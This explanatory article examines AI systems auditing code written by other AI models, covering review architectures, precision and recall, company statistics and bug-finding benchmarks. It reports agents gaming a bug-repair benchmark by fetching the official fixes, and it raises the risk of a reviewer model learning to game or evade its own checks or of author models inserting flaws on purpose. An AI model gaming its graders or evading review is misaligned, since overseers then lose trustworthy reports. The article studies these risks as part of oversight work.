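# Using AI systems to audit and explain the code of other AI systems

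## What is being proposed, and what counts as an AI system's code?

In an AI code audit, an AI system reads a computer program and reports on it. The report may list faults, meaning defects that make the program behave wrongly on at least one input, or it may explain in ordinary language what the program does. Programmers have long reviewed one another's code this way before adding it to a shared code base. Companies now use AI systems for some of this review because AI systems also write much of the code, and they produce more than the staff can read.

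The AI systems discussed here are language models, which are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of text. This ability lets them answer questions and write software on request. An agent is a language model with tools to open files, run commands and keep working at a task. In an audit, the author model is the model that wrote the code, and the auditor is the model that reads the code and reports on it.

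### How much code AI systems write

Most of the figures come from companies that sell the models. Anthropic, which develops Claude, stated in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a bundle of edits. Anthropic also concedes in the prospectus that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics.

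Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an earlier figure with a clearer basis. It reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines that engineers merged into the company's production code in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The company's leaders had already cited 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code, which may explain some of the difference.

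Google reports a similar rise. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn and 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). These firms are at the front of the field and have an interest in showing that their products work, so their figures are weak evidence of how much code AI writes at a bank or a hospital.

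For reviewers, the volume of code matters more than the share written by AI. Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), citing Anthropic's amended prospectus, reports that the company's engineers each added more than 45 times as much code on an average day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic's figure for the second quarter was eight times, so either the growth was extremely steep or the two figures count different things. The company calls lines of code an imperfect measure and says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Even eight times as much code is more than a reviewer can read as carefully in the same hours, and Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck.

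The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has partly accepted this. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of the product and that the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of its code. One proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

*Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers that is not itself an AI developer. The survey drew answers from 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed it. Of the respondents, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.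 Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery for 45%, and 67% said proposed changes had grown in size.

In the same survey, 82% of respondents said developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand before merging it. But 58% said they understand the code's intent and not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if readers conclude that human review cannot keep up. The answers are also self-reported, and only 22% of respondents said their organisations track the defects that reach production, so many of them had little hard data on how well their reviews work.

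### The proposal and its three forms

OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the gap between how much code AI systems write and how much people can thoroughly oversee. It argues that as this gap widens, so does the risk that AI-written code will introduce severe bugs and security holes, by accident or by intent, and that people can't simply assume the systems writing it are trustworthy. It proposes training a model to review every code change, as one of several layers of defence. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such reviewers on their own code.

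In the most common form of the proposal, the auditor reads a code change and lists suspected faults. An engineer or another program then acts on the list.

An AI auditor can also explain code. An engineer who has no time to read two thousand new lines can ask a model what they do and make a decision based on the answer. The 58% in the LeadDev survey who understand the intent of a change but not its details are the most obvious users of such explanations. They are also most at risk from a wrong one, because they have not checked it against the code.

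The model that wrote the code can do either job. This is convenient because the model is already at hand, but practitioners distrust this arrangement most. Paul Nashawaty, an industry analyst whom Kerner interviewed, accepts AI review but would not make the agent that generated the code its final validator. Asad Khan, whose company TestMu AI sells software testing, goes further, saying in TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* that a system independent of the model should validate anything the model produces.

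In TestMu AI's own survey, teams that use a language model to judge code ship code they do not understand at a rate of 29%, compared with 15% for other teams. This looks bad for AI review in general, and TechRadar presents it as a result of the practice, but the survey cannot show that AI judging causes the higher rate. Teams that already have more code they do not understand than they can handle have the most reason to bring in an AI judge, and that alone would produce the same pattern.

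### Three things that people call an AI system's code

"An AI system's code" can mean the programs that the system writes, such as a payroll tool, a phone app or a fix to an old software library. It can also mean the programs that train and run the system. These programs collect and clean the training text, carry out the training, pass users' requests to the finished model and give it access to tools. People sometimes also use the phrase for what the system has learned, which is not code in the ordinary sense.

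A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, a very long list of numbers. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the model text, measures how far the model's prediction is from the actual next piece of text, and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the error. Later, another program turns a user's question into numbers and combines them with the weights to produce an answer. An auditor can read both programs in full and confirm that the arithmetic is right, but this reveals almost nothing about why the model answers one question well and another badly, because that depends on the weights, which no programmer wrote.

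AI systems increasingly write the code used to train AI systems. According to Infobae's account of Anthropic's prospectus, Claude already helps with experiments, producing and processing training data, automated evaluations, and writing and reviewing code. Faults in training code can be hard to notice. A training run with a data-handling mistake may finish without an error message but produce a somewhat worse model, or one with a habit nobody intended. Infobae also reports that Anthropic told investors it does not expect to be able to use Claude safely to build successive generations of frontier models with full autonomy and without meaningful human supervision or understanding. An AI's explanations could supply part of that understanding only if they describe the code accurately.

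Using AI to audit a program raises the same questions whether the program runs a web shop or trains a model: how many faults the auditor finds, whether its explanations are accurate, whether it catches its own mistakes, and whether two models make mistakes in the same places. Learned weights need different methods and raise the separate question of whether one AI can explain what another has learned in training.

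### A small change and its audit

Suppose that a web shop charges 5 euros for shipping on every order, and its owner asks a model for a change: orders of 100 euros or more should ship free. That request is the specification, a statement of what the program is supposed to do. The author model produces this:

```python
def shipping_fee(order_total):
    if order_total > 100:
        return 0
    return 5
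```

The author model submits the new lines as a pull request, a proposed change to a shared code base that others can review before anyone merges it. The change contains a fault. The program charges the customer 5 euros instead of nothing on an order of exactly 100 euros, because the model wrote "greater than" where the specification calls for "greater than or equal to". The program handles every other total correctly.

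To establish that this is a fault, somebody or something has to decide what the right output is for an input of 100. Software testers call this an oracle. The oracle can be the shop's owner or an automatic test that checks for a fee of 0 at 100 euros. But a test's reliability depends on its source. If the author model also wrote the test, and tried only orders of 50 and 150 euros, the program passes despite the fault. If the model misread "100 or more" as "more than 100", it may even write a test that requires a 5-euro fee at 100 euros, which the faulty program would pass.

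An auditor that reports the problem at 100 euros has found a real fault. If it also warns that the function returns a fee for negative totals, that is a false alarm, because the checkout page rejects such orders before the function runs. Whether a warning is a real fault depends on what the owner wanted and on code elsewhere in the program, and real specifications are often incomplete. Trębacz and colleagues note that many apparent issues turn out to be false alarms or misreadings of what the user intended.

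The same four lines show how an explanation can go wrong. The summary "Orders of 100 euros or more ship free" is fluent and matches the specification, but it is false of this program. A faithful explanation would be that orders above 100 euros ship free and shipping costs 5 euros for an order of exactly 100 euros. A reader of the first version learns only what the program was meant to do, which the reader probably knew already.

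Precision and recall measure how well an auditor finds faults. If a pull request has ten faults and an auditor files eight reports, correctly identifying six of the faults, its precision is the share of its reports that are correct, six out of eight, or 75%. Its recall is the share of the faults that it reports, six out of ten, or 60%. An auditor can usually raise its recall by reporting everything that looks odd, but this lowers its precision. OpenAI chose to give up some recall for precision, reasoning that engineers stop using a tool that wastes their time.

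Precision and recall are rarely both known outside the laboratory. Anthropic ran its model Claude Mythos Preview on 281 open-source projects and collected 23,019 candidate security holes. By May 2026, external security firms had examined 1,900 of them and judged 1,726, or 90.8%, to be real, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. This high precision applies to the other 21,119 candidates only if they resemble the ones that were checked. The recall is unknown because nobody knows how many holes the projects contain.

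Anthropic's account of its own reviewer has the opposite gap, giving recall on known bugs but no count of false alarms. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. Anthropic also attributes the faulty code to its engineers, so the result bears on how well Claude catches people's mistakes rather than its own.

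### Who audits whom

An auditor can stand closer to the author model or further from it.

| Auditor | Usual name | What it has in common with the author model |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, in the same conversation | Self-review | The weights, and the whole exchange that produced the code, with the author model's reading of the task |
| The same model, in a new conversation | Fresh-session review, a kind of self-review | The weights; it sees the code and whatever specification someone supplies |
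| A sibling model from the same developer | Cross-model review | Often much of the training data and many of the training methods |
| A model from another developer | Cross-model review | Probably much of the same public code and text |

Real systems do not always fit into one row. Trębacz and colleagues describe OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer as "the same underlying model with different tasks", so this is self-review, even though the reviewing task had its own training. They watch for signs that the model is learning to game or avoid its own checks, but admit that no clean direct measurement exists. The 47% in the LeadDev survey are just as hard to place, because an agent that reviews code it wrote may do so in the same conversation or in a new one.

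The proposal's value depends on two questions. The first is whether the auditor's report is true. A false alarm wastes some of an engineer's time, but a false all-clear can do much more harm, because someone merges the code in reliance on it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could come to treat a clean review as a guarantee. The second question is whether the auditor misses the author model's mistakes. An auditor may find most faults in general and still miss most of those that a particular author model tends to make. If the web shop's auditor also takes "100 or more" to mean "more than 100", it will pass the change, and the owner will trust the program more even though it overcharges every customer whose order comes to exactly 100 euros.

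## How does an AI code auditor work, and why might checking be easier than writing?

Auditing a program looks easier than writing one because the author model has to get every input right, while an auditor can prove the program faulty with a single input that it handles incorrectly. In the web shop, an order of exactly 100 euros is enough, even though the program handles every other order correctly.

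Trębacz and colleagues argue that checking code takes less computing effort than writing it, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Writing a correct change often takes a broad search and many tokens, while refuting a proposed change usually takes a few targeted guesses about what could be wrong and a check of each. If that is right, a company can audit every change using a fraction of the tokens it took to write.

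Confirming that an input fails takes little work, but the auditor has to find the input first. Suppose the shop accepts order totals from 0 to 1,000 euros in whole cents, and only one of the 100,001 possible totals fails. A tester who tried a thousand totals at random would have about a 1% chance of finding it. An auditor that reads the code can do far better, because programmers often make mistakes at boundaries and the boundary here, 100, is written in the code. So checking is easier only if the auditor guesses well where to look and knows what the right output would be.

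### Why an audit cannot certify every program

To show that a program has no faults, an auditor has to rule out a failure on every input. A computer could try all 100,001 totals for the shipping function, but most programs accept far too many inputs for that. No shortcut works for every program either, as Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem covers any property of what programs do when they run, such as charging the right shipping fee on every order, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. No procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has that property.

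No procedure can always tell whether a program charges the right fee. Suppose one could. For any program A, we could write a new program that first runs A, ignores the result, and then charges the correct fee. The new program would charge the right fee on every order if A finishes, but would never charge anything if A runs forever. Checking the new program with the procedure would therefore show whether A ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine for every program.

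An AI auditor is a procedure running on a computer, so the theorem means it cannot be right about all programs. A person or a machine can still prove that a particular program is correct, or accept only programs in a restricted form that makes proof possible. A tool can also be reliable in one direction, for example by rejecting every faulty program along with some good ones.

When an auditor reports no problems, this means only that it found none, not that the code has none. According to Anthropic's documentation, for example, when its Code Review product finds no problems in a pull request, it reports that it detected no issues and gives the request a neutral status, which neither approves nor blocks it.

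The companies are nonetheless starting to let agents approve code. When Anthropic launched Code Review in March 2026, it wrote that approval was still a human decision (*Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, 2026). By November it was offering a separate agent, Claude Approvals, in beta. Teams write a policy for this agent, which can allow it to approve routine changes based on Code Review's findings (Help Net Security, *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*, 2026). Anthropic advises most customers to run it in observe-only mode first. It also warns that the tools may miss bugs and security holes (Kobie, *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, 2026). The argument that one bad input refutes a program supports using an AI to look for faults, but it doesn't justify treating an empty report as an approval.

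### From CriticGPT to auditors that search the code base

OpenAI built an earlier auditor, CriticGPT, to help human raters judge model-written code. Developers train chat models partly by having people rate answers, then adjusting the model towards the kind of answer that people rate highly. This training is only as good as the raters' judgement, and a rater can easily miss a fault in a long piece of code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used the same method to train CriticGPT to write criticisms of model-written code.

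Evaluators preferred the model's criticisms to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring model errors. The model also caught more faults than contractors OpenAI paid to review code. It found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless", though most of those tasks did not involve code. The model also invented faults, but contractors working with it reported fewer invented faults than the model alone and caught about as many real ones.

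Trębacz, who also worked on CriticGPT, and colleagues write that it suited simpler tasks but was not fit for everyday use. Most early attempts at AI review had the same weakness. They gave the model only the diff (the lines a change adds and removes), perhaps with a little surrounding code. This is fast, but it can miss the many faults that arise from how the new lines interact with code elsewhere.

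Cloudflare, which runs network infrastructure for websites, also tried this method. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the results: many vague suggestions, reports of syntax errors that did not exist, and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it. OpenAI had similar results when human evaluators assessed AI reviews of recent changes to popular open-source projects. Given only the diff, GPT-5 made many valuable comments but also raised many false alarms. When it could access the whole code base and run code, it caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review improved it further.

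### An audit, step by step

An audit today begins when someone opens a pull request. Some systems first discard files that nobody needs to review and decide how much effort to spend on the rest. The auditor then reads the diff and the author's description of what the change is for. At Cloudflare, two agents usually review a change of ten lines or fewer, while the full team reviews any change that exceeds a hundred lines or touches files that look relevant to security.

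The auditor then fetches other parts of the code base. In the web shop, it would search for every use of `shipping_fee` and find the checkout page that rejects negative totals. It might also find a page that promises customers free shipping from 100 euros. This reading sometimes uncovers faults that the pull request did not introduce. Anthropic gives an example from TrueNAS, an open-source storage system. While reviewing a change to the encryption code, the auditor found an older mistake in adjacent code that silently wiped a store of encryption keys at every synchronisation.

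Next the auditor forms hypotheses about what could go wrong. Anthropic's Code Review runs several agents at once, each looking for a different class of fault. Cloudflare uses up to seven specialists, including one for security and one for performance. It has found that the most useful instructions are about what to leave out. Its security agent may report only problems that are exploitable or concretely dangerous, and must ignore theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. In the web shop, one agent might suspect a fault at the 100-euro boundary, and another might suspect a fault in how the code handles negative totals.

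The auditor can now test each suspicion. OpenAI's auditor can run code, so it could call the shipping function with an input of 100 and see the 5-euro fee, which gives a failing input that anyone can reproduce. Anthropic's documentation describes a step that checks each candidate against actual code behaviour. An agent might do this by running the code or by tracing its logic without running it. Customers can also require that any claim about behaviour cite a file and line, so that an agent cannot infer what a function does from its name. Some faults are hard to test this way. Cloudflare reports that its agents struggle with faults that appear only when two parts of a program run in a particular order, because a static diff shows little about timing.

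Other agents then check what the first ones found. GitHub, a service that hosts shared code bases, uses two methods in its Copilot product, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026). In the cheapest version, four agents review the change independently, and Copilot publishes a finding only if enough of them report it. The more expensive versions add an agent that checks the findings and can open files outside the change. In one case, an agent warned that an app could crash if a product was missing. A separate file showed that the app already handled missing products, so Copilot had grounds to drop the warning. The same kind of check would rule out the false alarm about negative totals in the web shop.

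Voting removes false alarms, but it also discards some real faults. Suppose that each of four agents has a 40% chance of spotting a certain real fault and a 10% chance of raising a certain false alarm, and that they err independently. If one report is enough, the system publishes the real fault 87% of the time and the false alarm 34% of the time. If it requires at least two reports, those rates fall to 52% and 5%. But the agents may not err independently. If all four are copies of one model and share a misunderstanding, voting won't correct it, because they will all raise the same false alarm or all miss the same fault.

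Finally, the system merges duplicate findings, ranks the rest by severity and attaches each one to the relevant line of code. The web shop's owner would see one comment, on the line with the comparison, explaining that shipping is still charged on an order of exactly 100 euros. Cloudflare's system averaged about 1.2 findings per review across 131,246 reviews in its first month, and the company deliberately kept the number low.

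### How OpenAI's and Anthropic's designs differ

| | CriticGPT | OpenAI's Codex reviewer | Anthropic's Code Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Help people rate model-written code | Comment on pull requests | Comment on pull requests |
| What it reads | The code in one answer | The change and the whole code base | The change and the whole code base |
| Who does the work | One model | One model with extra training for review | Several agents with separate jobs |
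| Main guard against false alarms | A person working with the model | Training and instructions that favour precision | A separate step that checks each finding |

OpenAI has put most of its effort into the model. It trained Codex, its coding model, to make comments that are less likely to be wrong or trivial. Users can also trade recall against precision by instructing the model to report every possible issue or only the most certain and serious faults.

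Anthropic relies more on organising several agents. Those that search for faults can report ones they are unsure about, because other agents check the findings before an engineer sees them. This uses a lot of computing. At launch, an average review took about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25, whereas Cloudflare's average cost was $1.19 and GitHub's median cost ranged from $0.19 to $7.90, depending on the version. These prices are a poor guide to value for money, since the companies reviewed different code with different models. Anthropic has since added a choice between quick, standard and deep reviews.

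Both designs try to automate the contractors' job for CriticGPT, the removal of invented faults. But the contractors were people with their own judgement, while the agents that check a finding at Anthropic run on the same family of models as the agent that made it.

### When a comment is worth making

Each comment takes up an engineer's time, even when it is right. Trębacz and colleagues therefore want the auditor to make a comment only if its expected benefit is greater than its expected cost. With p as the probability that the comment is right, their formula for the net benefit amounts to

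$$pS - V - (1 - p)F$$

Here S is the cost that fixing the fault would save if the comment is right. V is the cost of having a person check the comment, whether or not it is right. F is the further damage done if the comment is wrong, such as an unnecessary change to the code.

OpenAI publishes the formula without numbers, but a made-up case shows how it works. Let a real fault cost 60 minutes if it gets through, let checking a comment take 5 minutes, and let a false alarm waste a further 20. The comment is then worth making if

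$$60p - 5 - 20(1 - p) > 0$$

This simplifies to 80p > 25, so a comment breaks even when it has about a 31% chance of being right. At 50%, it saves 15 minutes on average, and at 25% it loses 5.

The break-even point depends heavily on the stakes. If the fault is a security hole that would take 100 hours to clean up, a comment is worth making even if it has only a 0.4% chance of being right. If the fault is a spelling mistake in a private notebook that would make someone lose 2 minutes, the comment is never worth making, because checking it takes 5 minutes. OpenAI likewise observes that comments on style can be correct and still do more harm than good.

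Checking can also take much longer than 5 minutes. In a talk about the project, Maja Trębacz said she had first thought some comments on her own code were wrong, and needed an hour of investigation to see that Codex was right. Trębacz and colleagues also found that experienced engineers hired by OpenAI as evaluators struggled to judge comments on other people's code. This weakens the claim that checking takes little effort. An auditor may find a fault easily, but a person may still have difficulty confirming it unless the auditor supplies a failing input that settles the question.

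The rule also depends on the auditor estimating its own reliability accurately. If it estimates that a comment has a 50% chance of being right when the true figure is 25%, it will make comments that waste time while appearing to follow the rule.

### Auditors for training and auditors for people

OpenAI also uses automatic checks while it trains models to write code. The model attempts a task, a check scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. No engineer reads the check's reports, so they take up almost no human time. A false alarm also does little harm, because it mostly lowers the score of one attempt among a great many. If a false alarm is equivalent to losing 2 minutes and a missed fault is still equivalent to losing 60, the break-even probability falls from 31% to about 3%. An auditor used during training should therefore report almost anything suspicious.

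The two kinds of auditor also have different information. Training tasks can come with extra details about what counts as a correct answer, so an auditor used in training can enforce the instructions exactly. An auditor that serves engineers has to infer what they wanted from an incomplete specification, and it must not claim to know their intentions when it doesn't.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that using one auditor for both jobs could make it fail at both. A model in training may learn to pass an over-sensitive check by writing extremely cautious or stilted code, which people would find frustrating to work with. OpenAI therefore trains the auditor for people as a separate task, although it also monitors how well that auditor grades code written by Codex.

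### What the companies report from daily use

OpenAI reports that its auditor comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. The pull request's author changed the code after 46% of those comments, and after 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. OpenAI takes the small difference as a sign that the auditor is about as effective on Codex's code as on people's, but concedes that the two groups may differ in other ways.

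These figures come from the company and measure what people did with the comments. An author may accept a wrong comment to get the change merged, or ignore a correct one because the fault is too minor to fix. Codex also often helps make the change, so the person's agreement is not always an independent check. Most importantly, a fault that the auditor misses produces no comment and affects neither percentage. The 46% could be the same even if Codex overlooked half of its own faults, as long as it commented sensibly on the rest.

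Anthropic's figures have a similar weakness. After it introduced Code Review, the share of its pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The auditor found issues in 84% of changes of more than a thousand lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes of fewer than fifty lines. Anthropic says its engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect, but an engineer may ignore a bad comment without marking it, and the comment is then not counted as incorrect. This may partly explain why Anthropic's figure looks so much better than OpenAI's, where roughly half the comments led to no change.

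*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) gives a fuller account of Anthropic's practice. Claude runs the tests before anyone opens a pull request, and a second agent reviews the diff in a new conversation. Several agents then look for faults, others vote on each finding, and a separate review covers security. An automatic classifier then decides, based on risk, whether the change needs approval from zero, one or two people. From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team later had to undo fell by more than 40%.

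That fall is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the AI review contributed. The team was changing several parts of its process at once, and nobody undoes a change because of a fault they haven't noticed. The team still has no mechanism to require more human approvals if faults begin to rise, according to *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, an article in the Japanese trade publication @IT. Its engineers want one before they let more changes through without human approval.

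The same account explains why the pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review in one night. The team traced the lines that the auditor kept flagging and found that about 59% had been there since the first round. The auditor was finding a few more old faults each time, so its earlier reports had been far from complete. This illustrates the point about empty reports, since an auditor can read the same code many times and still find something new.

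Anthropic responded by changing the rules for repeated reviews, and the share of internal pull requests that passed after one round rose from 65% to 78%. The share that needed five or more rounds fell from 8.9% to 1.5%. This saved time, but it is weak evidence that the code improved. paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, notes that the auditor now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. Such a limit lowers the number of rounds whether or not faults remain. Shorter reviews matter to the team because, as @IT reports, an agent that wrote the code will respond to even the most trivial comment, and each response sets off another review. In OpenAI's formula, this increases the time lost to a false alarm. If a false alarm took 60 minutes instead of 20, the break-even probability in the made-up case would rise from 31% to 54%.

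### Testing whether checking is cheaper

OpenAI tested the argument about effort more directly. Its researchers collected comments that an earlier, strong auditor had made and people had confirmed as correct. They gave a newer auditor the same code and varied its thinking budget, the number of tokens it could use before answering. Even with a small fraction of the tokens used by the model that wrote the code, the auditor found a large share of the serious faults. A bigger budget mostly helped it judge how certain it was and avoid false alarms.

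This supports the claim that checking can take less effort than writing. But the auditor did consistently better on human-written code than on code by Codex, and as the researchers cut the budget, its recall fell faster on Codex's code. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to check. Perhaps Codex makes fewer obvious mistakes, and the remaining ones take more reasoning to find. The auditor may also tend to accept code that it would have written itself, since the same underlying model wrote the Codex code. The test cannot separate these explanations.

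The arrangement at Anthropic is much the same. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, reports that Claude also reviews the code it writes for the team, and paddo objects that every AI auditor in the process is Claude. OpenAI's test cannot reveal faults that every generation of auditors misses, because it contains only faults that an earlier auditor had found and a person had confirmed.

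## How many real faults do AI auditors find, and what do they miss?

An auditor's recall is the share of a program's faults that it finds. Calculating it requires a complete list of the faults, which nobody has for a sizeable program, so researchers calculate recall over the known faults instead. Suppose a program contains 50 faults, 20 of them known. An auditor that finds 15 of the known faults and 3 of the others has a measured recall of 75%, but its true recall is 36% (18 of 50). The measured figure is accurate only if the auditor finds unknown faults at the same rate as known ones, which seems unlikely because people and earlier tools have already missed the unknown ones.

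### How researchers measure recall

One way to test an auditor is to plant faults in a program. Bug-Injector, for example, inserts standard types of bug into real programs and supplies an input that triggers each one, according to CybersecTools' *GrammaTech Bug-Injector*. Researchers then know where every planted fault is and can make as many as they need. But an auditor that finds faults made from templates may do worse on the mistakes that programmers and models make themselves. The program also has faults that nobody planted, so a report that matches no planted fault may still be correct.

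Researchers can instead use historical faults. They give the auditor a version of a program from before its developers fixed a known bug, and check whether it finds the bug. These are real mistakes, and the fix shows what the program should have done. However, this method only tests for faults that somebody noticed and thought worth fixing, and the auditor may be able to look up the fix.

When researchers at Northwestern University asked AI agents to repair 112 historical security bugs, some agents looked up existing fixes. According to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026), one agent fetched the official fix from the web within its first four actions. Another searched the project's history and reproduced an earlier, related fix almost line for line. A third read a configuration file that pointed to the correct patch. An AI auditor with the same access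 could find bugs the same way. Separately, telling the agents how to build and test the code raised their success rate on C and C++ bugs by 20 percentage points.

In live use, an auditor reads current code and people check what it reports. This can reveal previously unknown faults and measure precision, but not recall. Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many faults remain from the overlap between two auditors' reports, but only if the auditors don't tend to miss the same faults.

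### Anthropic's test on 21 logic bugs

The most informative recent test is in Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), which uses historical faults to compare four ways of finding logic bugs with a language model. A logic bug makes a program break an invariant, a rule that it should obey. The web shop's shipping function has such a bug, because it returns the wrong fee at 100 euros without crashing. Most automatic tools look for crashes, so they rarely detect logic bugs.

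The 21 bugs became public between 2016 and 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*. Nine came from the database engine SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from the compression programs zstd and Brotli. The researchers gave the model the unfixed code. In each run, it could submit up to 1,000 inputs, and it got credit if any of them made the faulty and repaired versions behave differently. In the web shop, an order total of 100 would count. With this scoring method, no one has to judge whether a written report describes the right bug.

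The four methods were:

- Agentic code review, in which the model explores the code, forms a hypothesis about a fault and tests it.
- Informal correctness proofs, in which the model tries to argue in ordinary language that the code obeys its rules. A step that does not hold points to a possible bug.
- Fuzzing with a model's help. A fuzzer runs a program on very many generated inputs and watches for something to break.
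- Symbolic execution directed by a model. An engine treats the inputs as unknowns, as in algebra, and solves for values that would lead the program to a particular point.

The researchers ran each method with Claude Mythos 5 three times per bug and counted the bug as found if any run found it. They did this both with the source code alone and with the violated rule added.

| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when given the violated rule |
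|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution directed by a model | 0 of 21 | 2 of 21 confirmed by the engine |

In the last of these trials, the model had already found 13 bugs by reading the code, but the engine could confirm only two of them. The elaborate tools added little to what the model could do by reading, and Anthropic concludes that the simplest methods worked best.

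With three runs per bug, the audits found 11 of the 21 bugs, a combined recall of 52%. The average run found between 17% of the bugs, if each of the 11 turned up in only one run, and 52%, if each turned up in all three. A company that audits each change once should expect recall in that range on similar bugs.

The score also doesn't penalize wrong inputs, so it doesn't measure false alarms. An engineer could not check 1,000 suggestions per bug. The researchers assumed that a successful input came from correct reasoning about the rule, but with that many attempts, a few successes could be luck. Luck probably doesn't explain many of them, because fuzzing, which relies on trying many inputs, found nothing from the code alone.

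### Knowing what the program should do

Once Mythos 5 had the rule, it could trace the code and construct a failing input for nearly every bug. Its main difficulty when given only the code was therefore working out what to look for. Anthropic's researchers similarly describe "forming the hypothesis given only the source code" as a continuing challenge.

Researchers faced this problem long before language models. In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, Engler, Chen and colleagues wrote that a major obstacle to finding errors is not knowing the rules, which programmers often leave undocumented. They inferred from the code what its programmers believed, then looked for contradictions. In the web shop, the page that promises free shipping from 100 euros contradicts the function that charges for it. An auditor can find this fault from the code base alone only because the page states the rule. If the owner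 had stated the rule only in a conversation, the code base would not contain this contradiction.

The gap between 11 and 20 still overstates what a good specification would achieve. The researchers gave the model the one rule that the program broke, which supplied missing knowledge but also narrowed its search. A real specification may contain hundreds of rules, nearly all of which the program obeys, and the auditor would have to work out which to investigate.

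AI auditors can find many more faults when told what to look for, even if they already have the knowledge to find them. In Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped*, five leading models wrote code prone to ten common failures in live systems and then reviewed their own work, over 3,000 trials. They caught about 13% of the failures when asked for a general review and 100% when asked directly about the relevant danger.

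One task was to write a program that retries a failed request after waiting one second, then two, then four. The models' reviews usually approved the code. But if a service fails while 1,000 clients are using it, they will all retry at the same times, which can bring the service down again. When asked what would happen if 1,000 clients retried at once, every model explained the problem and recommended adding a random delay.

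So the models could identify this danger when asked about it, but did not check for it unprompted. The 100% figure is less impressive than it looks, because anyone who knows to ask about 1,000 simultaneous clients has already found most of the problem. A fairer test would also ask the same question about code that handles the danger correctly and count the false alarms.

A more practical approach is to have a model infer the rules and write them in a form that a machine can check. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, built an agent that infers properties of Python programs from their code and documentation, then generates inputs to look for violations. CODE-AUGUR, the system in *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, writes the inferred rules into the program as assertions, which are lines of code that report an error when a condition is false. A fuzzer then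 searches for inputs that make these assertions fail. On two benchmarks, CODE-AUGUR found 34% to 370% more bugs than leading AI agents.

Fuzzing did poorly in Anthropic's test, but the benchmarks differ, and an assertion lets a fuzzer detect a logic bug that would otherwise be silent. The weak point is the inferred rule, because a model that infers it from faulty code may write an assertion that treats the fault as correct, just as a mistaken author model can write a test that does so.

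### Newer models and remembered bugs

Anthropic also tested nine of its models on the 21 bugs using agentic code review, giving them only the code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Part of this improvement may be because the newer models' training data covered more of these bugs, since the developers had published the fixes.

To test for this, the researchers asked each model about the bugs without showing it any code. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 recalled none. Sonnet 5 claimed to remember three, but it was about as likely to claim to remember bugs that the researchers had invented. Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the 10 bugs made public up to 2024, but at most one of the 11 made public after that.

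Nine of the 21 bugs were unfamiliar to every model, and these give a cleaner comparison.

| Model | Found, of all 21 bugs | Found, of the nine that no model recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 15 | 5 |

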